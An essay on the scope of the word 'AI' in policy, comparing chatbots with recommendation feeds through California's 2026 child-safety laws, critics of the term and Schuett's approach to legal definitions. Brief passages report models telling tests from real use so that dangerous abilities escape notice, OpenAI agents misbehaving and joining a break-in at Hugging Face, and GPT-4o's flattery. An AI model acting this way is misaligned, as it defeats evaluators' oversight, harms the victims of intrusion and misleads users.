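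The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a ballot measure proposed in California in January, begins by declaring that any use of AI by children must be safe. It defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, so TikTok's feed qualifies. But its main duties, including a yearly independent audit, apply only to "covered" systems, those that primarily simulate human conversation. A parent who used "AI" in the broad sense would wrongly expect the measure to cover TikTok, while one who thought "AI" meant chatbots would guess its scope correctly. Either sense of the word can therefore mislead people, depending on which one the drafters had in mind.

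### Feeds under the name "social media"

Discussions of AI that cover only language models leave out feeds, but feeds get plenty of attention under another familiar name, "social media".

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 bills on children's online safety. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that one of them, AB 1709, requires social media companies either to turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and similar features for children under 16 or to exclude them. Another, SB 1119, restricts companion chatbots, which are chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Newsom told reporters that parents "can't compete with the algorithms". The headline of CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* (2026) also listed "AI chatbots" separately. People in California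 were therefore using "AI" in the narrow sense on the day the state adopted one of its strictest laws on social media.

Feeds were in public view at the time. The legislature had passed AB 1709 about a week after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to American states that accused it of harming children through its products' features, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026).

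The premise, and therefore the argument against the narrow use of "AI", is more convincing for systems with no other everyday name than for TikTok. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, describe software that predicts how long patients in Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, will need care. It estimated that an 85-year-old woman would be ready to leave care in 17 days. Her insurance then stopped paying, although she was still in severe pain and could not push a walker without help. Few patients would know what to call such a program if "AI" meant only chatbots.

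### Whether the risks get too little attention

Narayanan told Princeton Engineering that policymakers were mainly concerned with generative AI, while predictive AI had by far the most impact on people's lives. This is an expert's opinion, given about two years after ChatGPT's release, and he offered no measurement of attention or impact. The examples he and Kapoor gave were decisions about jobs, bail and medical care, not the ranking of videos.

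To prove the premise for feeds, someone would have to show how much harm feeds do, how much attention that harm deserves, and how much it gets. The evidence on harm is mixed, and nobody has measured the rest. Even if news coverage of feeds had fallen after 2022, the cause might have been that chatbots were new, not that journalists called them "AI".

Attention to chatbots doesn't have to mean neglecting feeds, either. California's chatbot law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits children by default to one hour per session with a companion chatbot and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks or using excessive praise. The European Commission has asked TikTok for similar changes, including screen breaks. Legislators can evidently recognise compulsive use in both kinds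 of product while calling only one of them "AI".

The narrow use of "AI" may still make some connections harder to see. OpenAI's training on thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people, and something similar can happen when a platform trains a ranker on engagement. Someone who regards chatbots as AI and feeds as a separate subject may not think to compare the two. This harm is smaller than neglect, and the evidence for it is anecdotal.

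### The world with only one word for vehicles

People often quote Narayanan and Kapoor's imagined world, in which every means of transport is called a "vehicle", to argue for distinguishing between kinds of AI. In that world, people have a confused debate about whether vehicles harm the environment. When engineers make a breakthrough in rocketry, the media report that vehicles have become faster, and people call their local dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive. Fraudsters do well because customers cannot tell which claims are plausible.

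In this story the confusion comes from a word that covers too much. The inhabitants already call bicycles vehicles, so reminding them that bicycles are vehicles would not help. The analogy therefore shows a risk in answering the narrow use of "AI" by applying the word to everything. "AI harms teenagers" could be a claim about feeds, chatbots or fake nude images, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

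A small change to the story shows the danger of using a word too narrowly. If people became so excited about rockets that "vehicle" came to mean only a rocket, truck companies might argue that an old law requiring every vehicle to have brakes does not apply to them. Here a real category of machines has lost its name, whereas the confusion in the original story arises because people talk about different things without noticing.

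People in the real world avoid both problems by having a general word as well as specific ones. For example, a law about number plates can use "vehicle", while a law about helmets can use "bicycle". The analogy supports keeping "AI" as a general word and adding a more specific term, such as "feed", "chatbot" or "credit score", whenever the difference matters.

### Meaning as use

People who defend the narrow sense can reply that words mean what speakers use them to mean. On this view, computer scientists don't need to correct someone who uses "AI" to mean ChatGPT, because that person isn't making a mistake. Usage has already changed the meaning of "meat", which once meant food of any kind, and "computer", which once meant a person who did calculations. When someone says "I asked AI", the listener understands immediately, and explaining that recommender systems are also AI would add nothing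 useful.

Common usage matters in law too. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, writes that a legal definition should ideally follow the natural use of language, so that people without expert knowledge can apply it. He also cites a 1926 US Supreme Court ruling that a law violates due process if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. If most people understood "AI" as chatbots, a law that used the term for feeds and spam filters would be easy to misread.

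This defence succeeds against anyone who calls the narrow sense an error, but the narrow sense does not replace the broad one. Only about a third of the people in Pew's 2026 survey thought first of chatbots or language models. A doctor who asks whether you drink means alcohol, but water is still a drink. Similarly, a person who says "I asked AI" may mean a chatbot, but TikTok's feed can still be AI. When a statute defines a term, courts apply that definition instead of the everyday meaning.

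Everyday usage also follows no obvious principle that the law could borrow. Narayanan told Princeton Engineering in an interview that people call something "AI" only while it is at the cutting edge and its effects on society are dubious, which is his version of the AI effect. Recommendation feeds don't fit this pattern well, because their effects are still disputed, yet many people call them "the algorithm" rather than "AI".

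### "AI" as a marketing term

Other critics would give up the word in both senses. *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, argues that "AI" is a marketing term, which companies use when they profit from the belief that their product resembles a human being. Calculators are far better at arithmetic than people, but nobody sells them as AI. Companies that sold machine translation, speech synthesis and robots did not call their products AI until the 2010s, after deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, became practical and investors took an interest.

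In their book, Bender and Hanna recommend saying "automation" instead of "AI" and asking what is being automated. They distinguish five kinds: making decisions about people, classifying things such as photos, recommending, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. Feeds are automated recommendation. Bender and Hanna think the shared label "AI" makes each product seem cleverer than it is. If people imagine a photo-sharpening tool and a fluent chatbot have the same "intelligence", they may also trust software that decides who receives social benefits.

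Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the marketing back to the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, for which McCarthy needed a name that would tie diverse problems together and appeal to funders. She writes that people keep using the term to mean different things, so a discussion without a working definition risks becoming incoherent.

Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, apply a similar argument to legislation. Williams works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), and Winters for the Consumer Federation of America. They list dozens of technologies that people call AI, from ChatGPT to fingerprint readers, including the systems that order social media feeds. They point out that none of the "AI bills" in that year's legislative sessions regulated all of these.

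Williams and Winters mainly worry that the word "AI" helps companies resist regulation. When legislators group new technologies with older systems whose harms are well documented, every bill looks like a vote on technological progress, and a rule about software that sets rents can seem to threaten a cure for cancer. They want legislators to name a technology, a setting or a harm instead. For example, they suggest banning chatbots from conducting therapy and requiring developers to test decision systems for accuracy and bias before selling them. The failed federal moratorium on state AI laws supports their concern, because its broad definition of AI put laws on children's feeds at risk.

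Another practical reason to be specific is that different kinds of software need different remedies. *Not Everything is AI*, a newsletter post timobrien wrote while the EU was drafting its AI Act, discusses COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer keeps the method secret. If the program is an ordinary formula, a legislature can order the company to disclose it. If it were a deep neural network, disclosure would explain little, and regulators would have to rely on regular audits. Whether the post is right that COMPAS is not AI depends on whether people or data determined its formula, but the point about remedies is sound either way.

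A feed needs both remedies. Outsiders learned something useful when X published the weights in its scoring formula, because people had chosen those numbers and anyone can read them. A parent would learn nothing from the 1.1 billion parameters of Douyin's ranker if they were published.

The marketing critics are right that the label "AI" can help to sell things, but it can still have another meaning. Bender herself describes AI as a research field that has had its own conferences since 1969. She also overgeneralizes when she writes that the technologies called AI are all separate and built for a single purpose. That is true of a protein model and a recommendation feed, but not of language models. For example, YouTube's engineers turned one into a recommender.

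Williams and Winters suggest replacing "AI" with "automated systems" as the general term, and Bender and Hanna suggest "automation", but both terms are even broader than "AI". They include a newest-first feed and the timer on a washing machine. Some general word seems unavoidable, and any general word can be vague.

Marketing may also explain why companies don't call feeds AI. In experiments by Langer and colleagues, people trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence", so a platform may benefit from calling its feed an algorithm. If critics stopped using "AI" altogether, they would leave that choice of words unchallenged.

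### A separate forum for general-purpose AI

Some experts discuss only general-purpose systems because they consider the risks of those systems distinct and potentially much graver. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers only AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and only "emerging risks" at the frontier of that AI's capabilities. Its examples of such AI include language models, image generators, robots and agents, but no recommender systems.

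In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from actual use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release. A ranker cannot design a pathogen or break into a computer, because it can only score existing items.

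Bengio and colleagues also argue that policymakers most need expert help where the evidence is scarcest. Policymakers who act too early may adopt useless rules, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. Researchers can run experiments on thousands of feed users and measure average effects, but they can't study a catastrophe that way.

The report covers evidence from before December 2025 and concludes that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, and METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

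Other expert groups have set similar limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows the Safety Report in using "AI systems" to mean general-purpose ones, and explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines its subject by capability, sets no fixed threshold for size or computation, and includes frontier models for specialised fields. A video ranker would be unlikely to meet either definition.

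This argument supports having a separate forum, but not equating AI with language models. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt it to many tasks. They also state their report's scope at the start and call it "general-purpose AI". Kapoor and Narayanan insist on distinguishing between kinds of AI, but evidently they can support a forum for one kind, since Kapoor was one of the report's writers and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

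A narrow scope does have drawbacks. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition leaves these to other bodies, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, and this works only if those bodies take them up.

Some risks also depend on general-purpose models and feeds together. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. But the effect on a country also depends on how many people see the text. Suppose somebody uses a language model to write 1,000 misleading political posts. If a platform's ranker shows each post to 50 people, the posts get 50,000 views, and if it shows each to 5,000 people, they get 5 million. Experts who studied only the language model would miss this hundredfold difference.

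### A bill on "AI used by children"

Wording matters most when it determines who has to do what. Suppose a legislator proposes a one-sentence bill: "Companies must commission a yearly independent audit of AI used by children." Without a definition, a chatbot's owner would expect to be covered, while a feed's owner might argue that the public no longer calls feeds AI. The legislator could keep "AI" and define it, replace it with more specific terms, or describe the function and the risk that justify an audit.

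In a paper first written in 2019 and later revised to discuss the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, Schuett recommends that laws describe the risk. He tests definitions of AI against six requirements. A legal definition should not include too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. In his judgement, existing definitions clearly meet only the flexibility requirement. For instance, they cover game-playing programs that need no regulation, and many rely on intelligence, which is hard to define.

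He would instead ask what causes the risk, which could be any of three things: how engineers build a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. Because none of these is enough by itself, he suggests combining them. His example is a law covering facial recognition systems that are built with supervised learning and used for police purposes. For the children's bill, his method might produce this wording: "systems that select, order or generate material for a child, adapt to that child's behaviour, and foreseeably lead to compulsive use or self-harm". This wording leaves out how engineers build the system because a handwritten formula could do the same damage as a neural network.

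The table shows what each version would cover. The broad definition is the 2021 American one, and the specific names are "companion chatbots" and "addictive feeds", as California defines them.

| System | Undefined "AI", read as chatbots | Broad definition of AI | Specific names | Function and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| TikTok's For You feed | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
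| Handwritten formula using the child's past activity | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Learned recommender at a film service without user uploads | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Newest posts from followed accounts | No | No | No | No |
| Spam filter | No | Yes | No | No |

The broad definition covers both ChatGPT and TikTok, but it also covers the spam filter and misses the handwritten formula. It could be expensive, too. If an app for teenagers contains a chatbot, a learned feed and 18 minor learned models for jobs such as correcting spelling and blurring photo backgrounds, the company would have to pay for 20 audits, of which perhaps two would be worthwhile. A broad definition works better for a cheaper requirement. If the bill only required companies to publish a list of the learned systems in their products, including the spelling model would do little harm.

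With specific names, the company would need only two audits and would know in advance which ones, but the names leave some systems out. California's statute, as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, excludes sites where users interact only through purchases or reviews from its definition of an "addictive" service. A shopping app could therefore use a learned feed to keep a 14-year-old browsing all night without needing an audit. The film service's recommender would not need one either, because it does not rank other users' posts.

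The wording based on function and risk covers the handwritten formula, could cover the shopping app, and leaves out the spam filter. Its weakness is that its column, the last in the table, has no plain "yes". Somebody has to decide whether compulsive use was foreseeable, and the company would have to examine all 20 of its models to know which needed an audit. Schuett's own assessment has a similar limit, since he concedes that each of his three kinds of cause would miss some dangerous systems if used alone.

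California's AB 1709 shows how hard it is to describe a risk precisely. According to a California Assembly analysis, the April 2026 version defined an addictive feature as one that exploits users' psychology, is meant to maximise engagement and "foreseeably leads to compulsive use". This included any feature that learns from users' behaviour to prolong engagement, according to *AB 1709*, a guide by Assemblymember Lowenthal's office to the bill before its final amendments. That fairly describes a trained ranker without needing the word "AI".

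Two digital rights groups disagreed about the version that passed. EPIC (2026), which had helped narrow the bill from a complete ban on social media for children to a ban on certain features, praised it for targeting manipulative design while preserving children's access. Although the bill's definition of "addictive" features avoids the vague term "AI", the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Newsom that it was so broad that it would amount to a full ban for under-16s, Lecher reports.

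The audit bill would probably work best if it described the covered systems by function and risk, and also listed some that always count, such as companion chatbots and personalised feeds. Companies with the most obvious products would then know their duties immediately, and regulators could still cover the shopping app or products not yet invented. The legislator could keep "AI" in the title, but the term would not determine which systems the bill covers.

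The words "used by children" would need as much care. A child clearly uses a chatbot, but a company might say that the company, not the child, uses the algorithm that ranks videos. "Used by or on children" would cover both cases. Companies could also claim not to know which users are children. SB 1119 deals with this by making chatbot companies either determine a user's age or give every user most of the protections meant for children.
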